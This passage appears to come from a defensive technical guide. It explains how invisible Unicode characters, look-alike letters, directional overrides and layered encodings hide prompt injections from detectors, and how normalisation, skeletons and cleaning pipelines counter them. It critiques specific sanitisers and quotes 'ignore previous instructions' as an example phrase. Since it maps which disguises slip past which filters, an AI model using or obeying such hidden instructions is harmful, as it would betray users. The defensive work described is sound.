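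Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* offers another possible explanation for the OpenAI models' near-zero rates, which is that OpenAI removes tag characters. If it removes them before the text reaches the model, decoding rules and a code tool make no difference because there is nothing left to decode. Graves didn't check what text the models received, so his results can't confirm or rule this out. If the explanation is right, the low rates are due to OpenAI's filtering, and a different product built on a similar model might not have the same protection.

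Graves didn't test Google's models. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reports that Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail tried the technique on several leading models and found that Gemini was still vulnerable.

#### Newer models

Graves's study has a single author and covers only five models, all of which now have successors. His automatic marking was fairly rough. On questions without hidden text, it marked between 62% and 90% of answers correct, and Claude Haiku's score dropped from 82% to 62% when the model had the code tool. Graves attributes this to long answers that the marking program failed to match. The same program was also used to measure compliance. Large effects, like that of the code tool, should hold despite the marking errors, but small differences between models may not.

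There seems to be no comparable public test of invisible characters on newer models. Broader tests suggest that some now resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a smaller test from June 2026, in which twelve consumer chatbots each visited a page with a hidden instruction. One obeyed it and three warned the user. Its wording made clear that it was an instruction, so a better disguised one might have worked on more of the chatbots.

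Neither result shows how these models handle text they must first decode. A more capable model may be better at recognising an injection, but it may also be better at reading invisible characters, with or without a code tool. For that reason, Embrace The Red expects the risk from hidden instructions to grow as models become more capable.

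## What Unicode normalisation changes and what it leaves

Unicode can store many letters in more than one way. Normalisation rewrites them in one standard way, so a program can tell that two texts are the same and a keyword rule needs only one version of each word. None of the four standard forms (NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD) deletes invisible characters or directional controls, or replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets. A rule for "funding" therefore still misses the word in the phishing emails that Microsoft found, even if the detector normalises every message first.

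### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

The letter é has its own code point, U+00E9. A program can also store it as the letter e, U+0065, followed by U+0301, a combining accent that software draws over the preceding letter. Unicode treats the two versions as canonically equivalent because they represent the same letter and should look and behave the same. Two single characters can also be canonically equivalent, such as the angstrom sign, U+212B, and the Swedish letter Å, U+00C5. The angstrom sign has a separate code point only for compatibility with older character sets.

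Compatibility equivalence is looser. It connects characters that stand for the same letter, number or sequence but may look or behave differently. For example, the full-width ｆ (U+FF46), which is as wide as a Chinese character, is compatibility equivalent to an ordinary f. Superscript digits, circled digits, fractions and bold mathematical letters are also compatibility equivalent to their plain versions.

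The standard's character database records these relationships as decomposition mappings, which show the character or characters that each character breaks down into. Compatibility mappings have a tag, such as "wide" for full-width letters, while canonical mappings have none. A character with no listed mapping maps to itself.

### Decompose, reorder, recompose

The D in the names stands for decomposition and the C for composition. The K stands for compatibility, because C was already taken. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), the algorithm has up to three steps:

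1. Decompose. The program replaces each character with its mapping, and repeats this until nothing breaks down further. NFD and NFC use only canonical mappings, while NFKD and NFKC use both kinds.
2. Reorder. Every combining mark has a class number. Where several marks follow a letter, the program sorts them by number, lowest first. Ordinary letters have class 0 and stay where they are.
3. Recompose, for NFC and NFKC only. The program works from the front of the text and replaces each suitable pair, such as a letter and an accent, with a single character if the standard has one.

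The Vietnamese letter ệ, as in "Việt Nam", needs all three steps. Suppose an email contains it as ê (U+00EA) followed by a combining dot below (U+0323). Decomposition splits the ê into e and a combining circumflex (U+0302), so the text is now e, circumflex, dot. The dot has class 220 and the circumflex has class 230, so the program puts the dot first. NFD ends here, with three code points. For NFC, the program joins e and the dot into ẹ (U+1EB9), then joins that and the circumflex into ệ (U+1EC7). This letter can be stored in five canonically equivalent ways, and all five give the same result.

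The full-width ｆ has no canonical mapping, so NFD and NFC keep it. NFKD and NFKC replace it with the ordinary f (U+0066) during decomposition. NFKC's recomposition step doesn't restore the full-width letter because it uses only canonical mappings.

| Stored text | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ê and a dot below: U+00EA U+0323 | U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | U+1EC7 | U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | U+1EC7 |
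| full-width ｆ: U+FF46 | U+FF46 | U+FF46 | U+0066 | U+0066 |

NFC is a safe default for most text. It keeps every distinction that compatibility mappings would erase, and it takes little computation because most text is already in NFC. The Unicode Character Database marks every code point as "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each form, so a program can usually confirm in one quick pass that a text needs no change. Since Unicode 4.1, later versions can't change a text's normalised form unless the text contains characters that the earlier version lacked.

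Text joined from NFC pieces may not itself be in NFC. For example, if one piece ends in "a" and the next begins with a combining circumflex, NFC requires the two characters to be combined into â. An application that normalises a subject line and a body separately should therefore check the place where it joins them.

### What NFKC gains and what it costs

NFKC is more useful than NFC for keyword rules. It turns "ｆｕｎｄｉｎｇ" in full-width letters into "funding", and does the same for mathematical bold and circled letters. Without it, an operator would need a separate rule for every such alphabet.

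The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Under NFKC, 2⁵ becomes 25, and a grant of "1¼ million" becomes "11⁄4 million" because the fraction expands to 1⁄4 directly after the existing 1. These errors don't affect a keyword rule, but an assistant that summarises the normalised email would get the amount wrong. NFKC can also lengthen a text, since it replaces some single characters with as many as 18, and this could push a long message over a detector's length limit.

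None of the four normalisation forms removes accents. "Fúnding" keeps its accent because ú and u are neither canonically equivalent nor compatibility equivalent. Programs that ignore accents usually convert the text to NFD and then delete the combining marks. This extra step has side effects in languages that need the marks.

### Why invisible characters survive

The algorithm changes a character only if the database has a mapping for it, or if it is a mark that can move or combine. A zero-width space has no mapping, doesn't move because its combining class is 0, and never combines with a neighbour. The same is true of the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, the soft hyphen, the tag characters, the variation selectors in the two main ranges, and all the directional controls. If "funding" has the tag character U+E0020 after "fun", all four normalisation forms leave all eight code points unchanged.

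NFC leaves invisible characters in place by design. Normalisation is meant to merge different encodings of the same text, and deleting an invisible character can produce a different text. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. If NFC deleted that character, normalising a Persian document could change its meaning.

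Compatibility mappings replace a few invisible characters with others that are also invisible. Korean has several "fillers", blank characters that take the place of a missing part of a syllable. NFKC turns two of these, U+3164 and U+FFA0, into a third, U+1160. An operator who sees that NFKC changed the text could wrongly conclude that it had removed the blank.

Invisible characters can also interfere with normalisation. If a zero-width space is between an e and a combining accent, NFC can't join the two into é. If a program then deletes the space, the e and the accent are adjacent but still separate characters, so the text has to go through NFC again.

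Filters for white space don't reliably remove the zero-width space. The Unicode Consortium first classified it as a space character but later reclassified it as a format character because it controls line breaks. A program that strips white space by Unicode's current definition therefore leaves it in. Plain NFKC also leaves it in, though SentencePiece's variant of NFKC turns it into an ordinary space.

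### Deleting default-ignorable characters

Removing these characters takes a separate step. The simplest way to choose what to remove is the default-ignorable property, which marks code points that a system should hide if it doesn't support them. In Unicode 5.2, the property includes all format characters, all variation selectors and a list of extra characters, but excludes white space and three annotation characters, U+FFF9 to U+FFFB, according to the formula Simon Josefsson quoted in a mailing-list exchange with Davis (2011). Later versions also exclude a few visible format characters, such as Arabic signs that extend under a number.

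The property covers a little over 4,000 code points. Only a few hundred have a character so far, and the rest are reserved so that old software will hide any character the Consortium adds there later. If an operator instead lists today's invisible characters by hand, the list needs an update with every new version of Unicode, and it's easy to leave out obscure characters such as the Korean fillers.

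NFKC_Casefold applies the compatibility mappings, converts capitals to lowercase, deletes every default-ignorable code point, and puts the result in NFC. For example, it turns "FUN", a zero-width space, and "DING" in full-width capitals into "funding". The Unicode Consortium defines the operation formally in *Conformance*, a chapter of the standard.

Because of its name, NFKC_Casefold is easily confused with NFKC followed by case folding, which many programming languages offer as two separate operations. Python's standard library has the four normalisation forms and a case-folding function but no NFKC_Casefold. Running NFKC and then folding case converts the text to lowercase but leaves every tag character in place. The International Components for Unicode, a widely used software library, provides NFKC_Casefold.

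The Unicode Consortium designed NFKC_Casefold for comparing identifiers, such as variable names in a program, without regard to capitals. When applied to a whole email, it loses more than capitals. German "Fußball" becomes "fussball", the Persian word for "a letter" becomes "names of", and the emoji of a woman at a computer separates into a woman and a laptop. These changes matter little if the output goes only to a rule that matches English phrases, but they matter a good deal if the application also passes that output to the model, or if the detector is a classifier that uses capital letters as evidence.

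NFKC_Casefold also keeps the three annotation characters, because they aren't default-ignorable. They mark notes that belong beside a line of text. Most messages don't need them, but any one of them can split a keyword as a zero-width space can. An operator can use an explicit list to delete them and to keep other characters, such as the joiner between two emoji. The most practical choice is probably to combine the default-ignorable property with a short list of additions and exceptions, since the property includes obscure characters that a person would forget.

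### Look-alike letters

The Ukrainian letter і (U+0456) is Cyrillic, but in most fonts it looks identical to the Latin i (U+0069), so the two are classed as confusable in the Unicode standard. If someone replaces the i in "funding" with the Cyrillic letter, a reader sees the usual word, but a keyword rule written with the Latin i doesn't match.

NFKC doesn't change a word in which a Ukrainian і has replaced the Latin i. Its compatibility mappings are for variants of one character, such as the full-width and ordinary f, while these two letters belong to different alphabets and only look alike. Mapping the Ukrainian letter to the Latin one would put a Latin letter into every Ukrainian word with an і, and those words would no longer match a Ukrainian dictionary. NFKC_Casefold also lowercases letters and removes invisible characters, but this doesn't help because the і is already lowercase and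 visible.

#### How a skeleton works

Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Consortium's standard on security mechanisms, has a separate procedure for look-alikes. It converts a text into a "skeleton", and two texts count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. Leaving aside the direction of the text, the procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the text to NFD.
2. Delete all default-ignorable code points.
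3. Replace each character with its prototype, the character or characters that represent everything of that shape. A data file lists the prototypes, and a character without an entry is its own prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

The prototype of the Ukrainian і is the Latin i, so the altered "funding" and the ordinary one have the same skeleton. The second step also removes tag characters, zero-width spaces and soft hyphens.

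A skeleton isn't usable as text because it replaces some characters with lookalikes. The digit 1 and capital I both become a lowercase L, and "m" becomes "rn", which looks similar in many fonts, so "mention" becomes "rnention". The Unicode Consortium writes that skeletons aren't meant for display and compares them to a hashcode, a value used only to check whether two things are the same. Skeletons can also change between versions of Unicode, so an operator who stores them has to recalculate them after an update.

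A detector therefore needs skeletons of the phrases on its list too. Otherwise, a rule for "mention" wouldn't match "rnention" in the text. Capital letters complicate the comparison. The skeleton of "FUNDING" is "FUNDlNG", with a lowercase L, which becomes "fundlng" when lowercased and doesn't match "funding". Lowercasing before calculating the skeleton fixes this word, but it loses the resemblance between a capital I and a lowercase L. Paultendo's blog post *confusable detection without nfkc* describes a system that calculates the skeleton first for this reason. A detector that does the same needs an additional entry for the version in capitals.

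#### Names and ordinary text

The Consortium developed skeletons for short identifiers such as domain names and user names, where a false match does little harm. If a new user asks for a name that has the same skeleton as an existing one, the website can ask them to pick another. Ordinary text has many more accidental matches. "Modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton, because the skeleton replaces the m at the end of "modem" with "rn". The system that paultendo describes drops the mapping from m to rn to reduce false positives.

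Converting text to skeletons affects Cyrillic more. The Russian word "сор" (litter) consists of three letters with Latin look-alikes, so its skeleton is "cop". A detector that searched the skeletons of Russian emails for short English words would find some that nobody wrote. Searching for longer phrases is safer, because few Russian sentences consist only of letters that look Latin.

Technical Standard 39 also describes a check that leaves the text unchanged. A program looks up which scripts each character of a word can belong to and keeps the scripts that all the characters share. Digits and most punctuation belong to every script, so they don't affect the result. If no script remains, the word is mixed-script. "Funding" with a Ukrainian і fails this check because no script contains both that letter and a Latin f.

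Mixed-script words are unusual, so checking for them seems to give a better signal for whole messages than a skeleton match, but it can still flag ordinary text. The symbol µm, for a micrometre, normally starts with a micro sign that belongs to no particular script. NFKC replaces that sign with the Greek letter mu, so the symbol then mixes Greek and Latin. The check also misses words written entirely in look-alikes from one script. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "scope", whose five letters all have Cyrillic look-alikes.

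### Recovering the displayed order

Deleting a right-to-left override is not enough to recover the text the reader sees. If a sender stores "funding" backwards, as "gnidnuf", and puts an override in front, the reader sees "funding". NFKC_Casefold deletes the override but leaves the letters in their stored order, so it returns "gnidnuf".

That output accurately records what the model receives, apart from the missing control. The person read something different, so a detector needs both versions to check whether they differ.

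Technical Standard 39 has a procedure for recovering the displayed version, the bidirectional skeleton. It adds three steps before the ones above:

1. Put the code points in the order in which they appear on a screen, using the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm.
2. Move combining marks back behind their letters, since reversing a text puts them in front.
3. Replace brackets and similar signs with their mirror images where the screen would show them mirrored.

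When the input is an override followed by "gnidnuf", the first step reverses the seven letters and the later steps delete the override, leaving "funding". If the input is an override followed by "funding", the result is "gnidnuf", which is what that reader would see.

The operator has to choose a direction for the paragraph (left to right, right to left, or the direction of the first letter that has one), because the same stored text can look different in an English and a Hebrew paragraph. In Technical Standard 39, "skeleton" on its own means the bidirectional skeleton for a left-to-right paragraph. Some software follows older definitions that leave out the reordering, and some code also doesn't delete default-ignorable characters, so an operator should try a library on these examples before relying on it.

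To save time, the current standard also lets a program skip the reordering for left-to-right paragraphs if the text has no characters from the two classes of right-to-left letters. Taken literally, this rule gives the wrong result for an override in front of English letters. The override belongs to a class of its own and the letters are left-to-right, so the program would skip the reordering and return "gnidnuf". The shortcut is fine for identifiers that can't contain directional controls, but a detector should use it only after checking that the text has none.

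For long texts, even the complete procedure is an approximation. A screen reverses text line by line, so the displayed order depends on where each line ends, which varies with the width of the reader's window. A bidirectional skeleton treats its input as one isolated piece, which works for a name or short phrase but can't reproduce exactly what each recipient of a long email saw.

### Seven versions of "funding"

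The table gives the results under version 18.0 of the Unicode Consortium's *The Unicode Standard* (2026). "Unchanged" means the output has the same code points as the input. The last column uses the complete skeleton procedure, including the reordering.

| Stored text | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "funding" with a tag character inside | unchanged | unchanged | funding | funding |
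| "funding" with a zero-width space inside | unchanged | unchanged | funding | funding |
| "funding" with a soft hyphen inside | unchanged | unchanged | funding | funding |
| "funding" in full-width letters | unchanged | funding | funding | depends on the data file |
| "funding" with a Cyrillic і | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | funding |
| an override, then "funding" | unchanged | unchanged | funding | gnidnuf |
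| an override, then "gnidnuf" | unchanged | unchanged | gnidnuf | funding |

The skeleton procedure may not change every full-width letter. It starts with NFD, which keeps these letters, and then replaces only those that have an entry in the confusables file. Running NFKC first removes this uncertainty.

A plain search for "funding" succeeds on the NFC output in only one row, where an override precedes the normally stored word, and it would have succeeded there without normalisation. On the NFKC output, it also finds the word in full-width letters. On the NFKC_Casefold output, it finds the word in five rows but misses the ones with the Cyrillic letter and the reversed word, which are the two rows where a search of the skeleton succeeds. A rule that searches both the NFKC_Casefold output and the skeleton therefore finds the word in every row.

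The two outputs have to come from separate copies of the message. If a program calculates the skeleton from the NFKC_Casefold output, the override is already gone when the reordering starts, and "gnidnuf" stays backwards. NFKC doesn't cause this problem because it keeps directional controls.

The table covers only words that are at least partly visible. If someone writes a whole sentence in invisible tag characters, NFC and NFKC keep it, while NFKC_Casefold and the skeleton procedure delete it. An ordinary keyword rule finds nothing in any of the four outputs. Deletion keeps the sentence from the model only if the model receives the cleaned text instead of the original.

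## Cleaning input before detection

A detector finds more keywords if a program first removes invisible characters and replaces look-alike characters with the ones they imitate. After finding the "funding" emails, Microsoft advised defenders to "normalize before you match" and to clean text the same way before it reaches an AI system. However, the best text for a keyword search can be bad input for an assistant, because NFKC_Casefold and skeletons alter ordinary words. A cleaning program therefore needs several copies of each message, some to search and one to send to the model.

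### The steps in order

```
 1  raw = the text the application is about to send to the model
 2  store raw; work = raw
 3  repeat at most 5 times:
 4      before = work
 5      work = work with HTML and URL escapes decoded
 6      record every invisible character and directional control;
        spell out tag characters as ordinary letters and scan them
 7      lookalike = skeleton(NFKC(work))
 8      work = work without the recorded characters
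 9      work = NFKC(work)
10      scan NFKC_Casefold(work) and lookalike
11      if work == before: go to line 13
12  flag the text, because it kept changing for 5 rounds
13  clean = raw without invisible characters and directional
        controls, except where the context rule keeps them
14  clean = NFC(clean); repeat lines 13 and 14 on clean
        until nothing changes
15  scan clean
16  compare raw with clean and log the differences
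17  act on the most severe result; if it allows the text
        through, send clean to the model
```

"Scan" means running the detector. Pattern rules suit all the copies, while a trained classifier should mainly score `clean` because it keeps capitals and normal spelling.

HTML and URL escapes are codes that represent characters. For example, `&#105;` in a web page and `%69` in a web address both stand for the letter i. The program decodes escapes only in the search copy, because a web design tutorial may contain them as examples, which must reach the model intact.

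An escape can contain another escape, so the program repeats the decoding. This is what happens to "funding" with a zero-width space that someone has escaped twice:

| Round | At the start | After decoding | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `fun&amp;#8203;ding` | `fun&#8203;ding` | `fun&#8203;ding` |
| 2 | `fun&#8203;ding` | "funding" with a zero-width space | funding |
| 3 | funding | funding | funding |

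The third round changes nothing, so the loop ends. Normalisation can also reveal an escape, since NFKC turns a full-width percent sign into an ordinary one. The limit of five rounds is arbitrary, but without a limit, a stranger could keep the program busy with text escaped hundreds of times. Text that reaches the limit should count as suspicious, because the program hasn't finished decoding it.

### What fails when two steps change places

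| Wrong order | Effect | Does another round fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| deleting before decoding | in `fun&#8203;ding` there is nothing to delete yet, and decoding then creates a zero-width space | yes |
| decoding before NFKC, with no second round | an escape with a full-width percent sign stays encoded | yes |
| deleting before recording | the log shows no hidden characters | no |
| deleting before calculating the skeleton | an override disappears, so "gnidnuf" stays backwards | no |
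| folding case before decoding Base64 | `ZnVuZGluZw==`, which stands for "funding", becomes `znvuzgluzw==`, which decodes to gibberish | no |

Repeating the steps helps when one step's output needs more cleaning by another, but it can't restore information that a step has destroyed, so the program stores the raw text first and folds case last. The third row shows an easy mistake to make when following Microsoft's advice to strip tag characters and treat their presence as a strong warning sign. A program that strips the characters before counting them always counts zero.

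A single pass that deletes unwanted characters can create new ones. For example, deleting every "ab" from "aabb" leaves a new "ab". The AWS post *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes the same problem in Java, which stores each tag character as two halves called surrogates. When a complete tag character sits between two stray halves, deleting it joins them into another tag character.

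AWS repeats the deletion until nothing changes and also deletes stray halves. One pass is enough in Python, which doesn't join the halves. However, the published Java code looks for stray halves by checking only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it also deletes legitimate characters whose last 16 bits fall in the range reserved for halves, including the rare Chinese characters from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF. A cleaning program therefore also needs tests with harmless text.

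### Remove, mark, flag or reject

When a program finds an invisible character in a message, it can handle it in four ways. Here they are for "funding" with a tag character inside:

| Treatment | What the model receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | funding | leaves no trace and can damage legitimate text |
| Replace with a visible mark | fun[hidden character]ding | the keyword stays split |
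| Flag only | the original, invisible character included | the model still gets the hidden character |
| Reject | nothing | the user loses the whole message |

Removing invisible characters rejoins a keyword that they had split, and it keeps the model from seeing a whole sentence hidden in them. But some languages need these characters. The Unicode Consortium (2022) gives examples in Annex 31, its rules for identifiers such as variable names. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelt without its zero-width non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka has an unacceptable first syllable without its zero-width joiner. Removal also breaks combined emoji into separate ones and turns the Welsh flag emoji into a plain black flag.

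A visible mark shows a reader, and possibly the model, that something was hidden. It should give only the kind and number of characters, such as "[40 hidden characters]". Writing out the letters that the tag characters stand for would deliver the hidden instruction to the model in plain text.

Flagging keeps the evidence that someone hid text, which can matter more than the text itself. Someone who receives a flagged email can ask why a loan offer contains tag characters. If the characters are silently removed, the email looks like any other loan offer. But a flag alone doesn't protect the model, so the system also has to remove the characters or reject the input.

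Rejection suits narrow fields where nobody needs the characters. The programming language Elixir, for example, doesn't allow joiners or non-joiners in identifiers. Rejection is usually too strict for emails and documents, but some products offer only that. According to AWS, the "denied topics" feature of its Bedrock Guardrails can detect or block text with tag characters but doesn't return a cleaned version. AWS advises customers to test the feature for false positives on their own traffic.

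For most assistants, it is probably best to remove the characters from the model's copy wherever the language doesn't need them, and to flag the message if the removed characters were out of place. The program should reject a message only when there is stronger evidence, such as tag characters that spell out a sentence.

### A rule for keeping joiners

Annex 31 lists the contexts in which a joiner or non-joiner makes a visible difference. A cleaning program can keep the character in those contexts and remove it everywhere else:

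- Keep a non-joiner (U+200C) between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian.
- Keep a non-joiner after a letter and a virama (a sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel) if another letter follows, as in Malayalam.
- Keep a joiner (U+200D) after a letter and a virama unless a dependent vowel sign follows, as in Sinhala.

Combining marks may stand in between. All the letters must belong to the same script, and the text must be in NFC. The annex writes the first condition as a regular expression:

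`$LJ $T* ZWNJ $T* $RJ`

Here `$LJ` is a letter that can connect to the next one, `$RJ` is a letter that can connect to the previous one, ZWNJ is the non-joiner, and `$T*` means any number of marks that don't affect joining. The Persian word for "a letter" has a non-joiner between heh, which can connect to the next letter, and alef, which can connect to the previous one, so the program keeps the non-joiner. If someone puts a non-joiner into "funding", the program removes it, because Latin letters don't connect in this sense and the word has no virama. The Consortium expects little effect on speed, since these characters are rare and the program has to check only where they occur.

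Emoji need their own exceptions. The annex advises software that accepts emoji to allow joiners, tag characters and the selector U+FE0F only in the sequences that Unicode defines. For tag characters, the safest rule is to keep only the three exact sequences for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. Allowing any tag characters after a black flag would let an attacker hide a sentence there.

*Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposes this change for Unicode 18.0, along with a formal definition of a "misplaced" default-ignorable character. A program can already flag a run of variation selectors, since only one can apply to each character.

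The joiner rules are for identifiers, and the Unicode Consortium notes that excluding a character from identifiers doesn't affect its use in ordinary text. The rules therefore don't cover some legitimate uses. Bengali, for example, puts a joiner before a virama in loanwords such as the one for "rally", but the annex leaves open whether to keep joiners in that position. The annex also doesn't cover textbooks that show the joined form of a letter by itself. Thai and Khmer text may need a similar exception for zero-width spaces. An operator with many users in one of these languages should ask a reader of that language to check the results.

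The rules can also keep characters that make no visible difference. In Tamil, most allowed sequences look the same with or without the joiner or non-joiner. The annex therefore recommends ignoring these characters when comparing identifiers, even if the software displays them. The pipeline above does this by deleting every joiner from `work` but keeping the necessary ones in `clean`.

### One text for the detector and the model

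If a detector cleans its own copy while the model receives the original, a hidden sentence still reaches the model. The same thing can happen by accident if an application decodes HTML after the scan, which turns a harmless-looking escape back into an invisible character. It can also happen if the application scans only the beginning of a long document but sends all of it, or saves an uncleaned web page and reuses it the next day without another scan. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) describes this last case as a general weakness of systems built on language models, because cached text can re-enter processing without a new check.

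An application can catch many of these errors by computing a hash (a short value that changes if the text changes) of `clean` when it scans the text, and checking it again just before the text enters the model's prompt. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, use a similar check to protect AI shopping agents. The program records the products and prices when it displays them, then accepts a shopping cart only if it matches that record, so a merchant can't change the listing in between.

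If an agent reads a cleaned document, corrects one sentence and saves the result, the file loses every soft hyphen and directional mark that the cleaning removed. The program should apply the correction to the raw file instead.

#### Matching the tokenisers

Schwarz also recommends testing whether the detector's tokeniser and the model's treat text the same way. Their token IDs will differ anyway, so it is better to convert each tokeniser's output back into text and check that an invisible character inside "funding" appears in both results or in neither. The test can ignore differences in capitals and spaces.

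Giving both systems the same tokeniser would remove the difference, but the detector would then need retraining because its network was trained on its current tokens. Cleaning the text before both tokenisers takes less work. The test is still worthwhile because the tokenisers may treat other rare characters differently.

#### Comparing raw and cleaned text

Schwarz also recommends comparing raw text with its canonical (standardised) form, logging the code points that cleaning drops, and escaping hidden characters to make them visible. He based this advice on a catalogue of 41 risk patterns and on tests in August and September 2025 of how models such as GPT-4o behave. The tests did not measure how well these measures protect models.

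Comparing the copies can show why a rule matched:

| Rule on the raw text | Rule on a cleaned copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| match | match | plain wording |
| no match | match | disguised wording, or ordinary typesetting |
| match | no match | cleaning removed something the rule needs, such as capitals |
| no match | no match | no listed phrase, but the log may still show hidden characters |

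The second row is the most useful, but it isn't proof of an attack. A web designer may put soft hyphens in every long word, so an article that quotes "ignore previous instructions" could match only after cleaning. A tag character in the same phrase would be much harder to explain as ordinary formatting.

When the copies get different results, the program should act on the most severe one. Louck and colleagues prove that, with this method, adding a check to their scanner can never turn a "block" into a "pass". The same is true of adding another copy of the text. However, more copies also mean more false alarms, since each one is another chance for a harmless text to match.

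The log also needs protection because it contains text written by strangers. In *enclawed*, Metere (2026) reports that during development, a line break inside a message could create a fake log entry. The program now replaces control characters before writing to the log. A program that needs the exact original as evidence can escape those characters instead.

### The enclawed sanitiser

Enclawed is a security-hardened version of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects language models to chat apps and other services. Its sanitiser changes untrusted text in five steps before the text enters a prompt:

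1. Replace control characters from 0x00 to 0x1F, except the tab, with the visible symbol U+FFFD.
2. Delete directional embeddings, overrides and isolates.
3. Delete U+200B to U+200D, U+2060 and U+FEFF.
4. Put a visible "user content" label in front of any line that begins like a speaker's turn in a chat.
5. Insert a zero-width character before any line of three backticks, so that the line can't close a quoted block of code early.

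The second and third steps delete 14 code points in total. The default-ignorable property covers several hundred existing characters, so most of them pass through:

| Default-ignorable characters | Does enclawed delete them? |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space, joiner, non-joiner, word joiner, U+FEFF | yes |
| Embeddings, overrides, isolates and their closing controls | yes |
| Directional marks (U+200E, U+200F, U+061C) | no |
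| Soft hyphen | no |
| Tag characters | no |
| Variation selectors | no |
| Korean fillers | no |

The sanitiser would therefore leave "funding" split in the emails that Microsoft found, and would pass a sentence written in tag characters to the model. Its developer, Metere, reports that all 356 of the framework's tests pass, including 95 that simulate attacks. Given these lists, none of those tests can have required the sanitiser to delete a tag character.

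A developer can avoid such gaps by using the property itself. The Unicode Consortium publishes the full list of characters with the property in `DerivedCoreProperties.txt`. Python cannot search for the property without an add-on package such as `regex`, as UnicodeFYI explains.

Because enclawed deletes every zero-width joiner and non-joiner regardless of context, it misspells Persian and breaks up emoji. Its description includes no decoding, normalisation or look-alike step, so "funding" in full-width letters stays unchanged. Metere describes the purpose as making hidden content visible to the model, but the second and third steps delete that content without marking where it was.

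The order of the steps causes further problems. The fifth step adds a zero-width character after the third has removed them all. If the application scans the result for invisible characters, it will flag the one it added. If another program or the tokeniser later strips zero-width characters, the protection disappears. A visible character would be more reliable.

Taken literally, the first step would also replace every line break, since line breaks are control characters and only tabs are exempt. The text would become a single line, so the fourth and fifth steps, which examine the beginnings of lines, could check only the start of the text. The code may also exempt line breaks without the paper mentioning it, and testing all five steps together would show whether it does.

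Unlike simpler filters, the sanitiser deletes zero-width characters before it looks for speaker labels in the fourth step, so a zero-width space can't hide a label. Metere doesn't claim that the sanitiser prevents prompt injection completely, and says the framework's keyword layer is deliberately thin because operators can add a dedicated detector.

### The payment-agent scanner

Louck and colleagues' shopping defence includes a scanner for the product descriptions that merchants write. It has 13 regular expressions, a comparison with 22 harmless texts, and a check for signs such as the name of a payment tool. They list which disguises it detects without a separate decoding step:

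| Disguise | Detected |
|---|---|
| Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes | yes |
| U+200B to U+200D | yes |
| HTML escapes | yes |
| Full-width Latin letters | yes |
| Instructions in six other languages | yes |
| Code blocks and HTML comments | yes |
| An identifier split across several fields | partly |
| URL escapes | no |
| Base64 | no |
| Several encodings combined | not tested |

The list omits tag characters, variation selectors and directional controls. It also gives only a yes or no, without saying how many texts each answer is based on, so "yes" may mean that the scanner caught only a few examples.

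Decoding URL escapes is easy to add to the cleaning step because a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits mark each one. Base64, which writes any data in 64 common characters, has no such marker, and many ordinary words are also valid Base64. For example, "fund" decodes to three bytes that aren't valid UTF-8. A program can therefore try to decode long runs of these characters and keep the result only if it is readable text. It has to do this before folding case because Base64 is case-sensitive.

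For combined encodings, Louck and colleagues recommend applying every decoder repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning it at each level, as the loop above does for two kinds of escape. They estimate that scanning a merchant's response takes about 16 milliseconds, far less than a call to a language model, so the extra scans should add little delay. If the decoders include decompression, the program also needs a size limit, because a small compressed file can expand enormously.

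No list of decoders will be complete. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives Base64, hexadecimal, ROT13 (which shifts each letter by 13 places) and Morse code as examples. A model may be able to read an encoding that the detector can't decode. In some of Schwarz's tests, models that were better at working out disguised requests were also more likely to act on them, though he found exceptions. He recommends treating all decoded text as untrusted until the system has classified it again. A detector can at least flag long strings that it can't decode.

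Better decoding wouldn't stop the attack that Louck and colleagues consider hardest to contain, in which a merchant falsely claims that a cheaper product has been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The claim is in plain language, with no instructions and no hidden or encoded text, yet in their tests it steered one Gemini model to the expensive product 73.3% of the time. They use the scanner only as a secondary defence, and ask the user to confirm if the agent picks the more expensive of two matching products and the user has set no budget.

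### Tests for a cleaning pipeline

| Input or action | Expected result |
|---|---|
| "funding" with a tag character, a zero-width space or a soft hyphen inside | the rule for "funding" matches, and the log names the character |
| `fun&#8203;ding` and `fun&amp;#8203;ding` | the rule matches both |
| "funding" with more layers of escapes than the limit | the program flags the text |
| `ZnVuZGluZw==` | the rule matches, or the documentation lists Base64 as a gap |
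| "funding" written entirely in tag characters | the log spells out the word, and the model's copy doesn't contain it |
| an override, then "gnidnuf" | the rule matches the look-alike copy |
| the Persian word for "a letter", "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala, the Welsh flag, a woman at a computer | the model's copy is unchanged, with no flag |
| a Chinese character between U+2D800 and U+2DFFF | the model's copy is unchanged |
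| a text with several lines | the line breaks are still there |
| cleaning the model's copy a second time | nothing changes |
| a document over the size limit with "funding" at the end | the program scans the end or doesn't send it |
| converting both tokenisers' output back into text | both return the same characters |
| changing one character after the scan | the application refuses to send the text |

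## False alarms, base rates and misleading benchmarks

If only one document in 10,000 contains an injection, more than 99% of a detector's alarms will be false, even if it catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless documents. Benchmark scores can overstate a detector's accuracy because many test sets resemble the training data or contain attacks that are easy to recognise.

### Thresholds and the ROC curve

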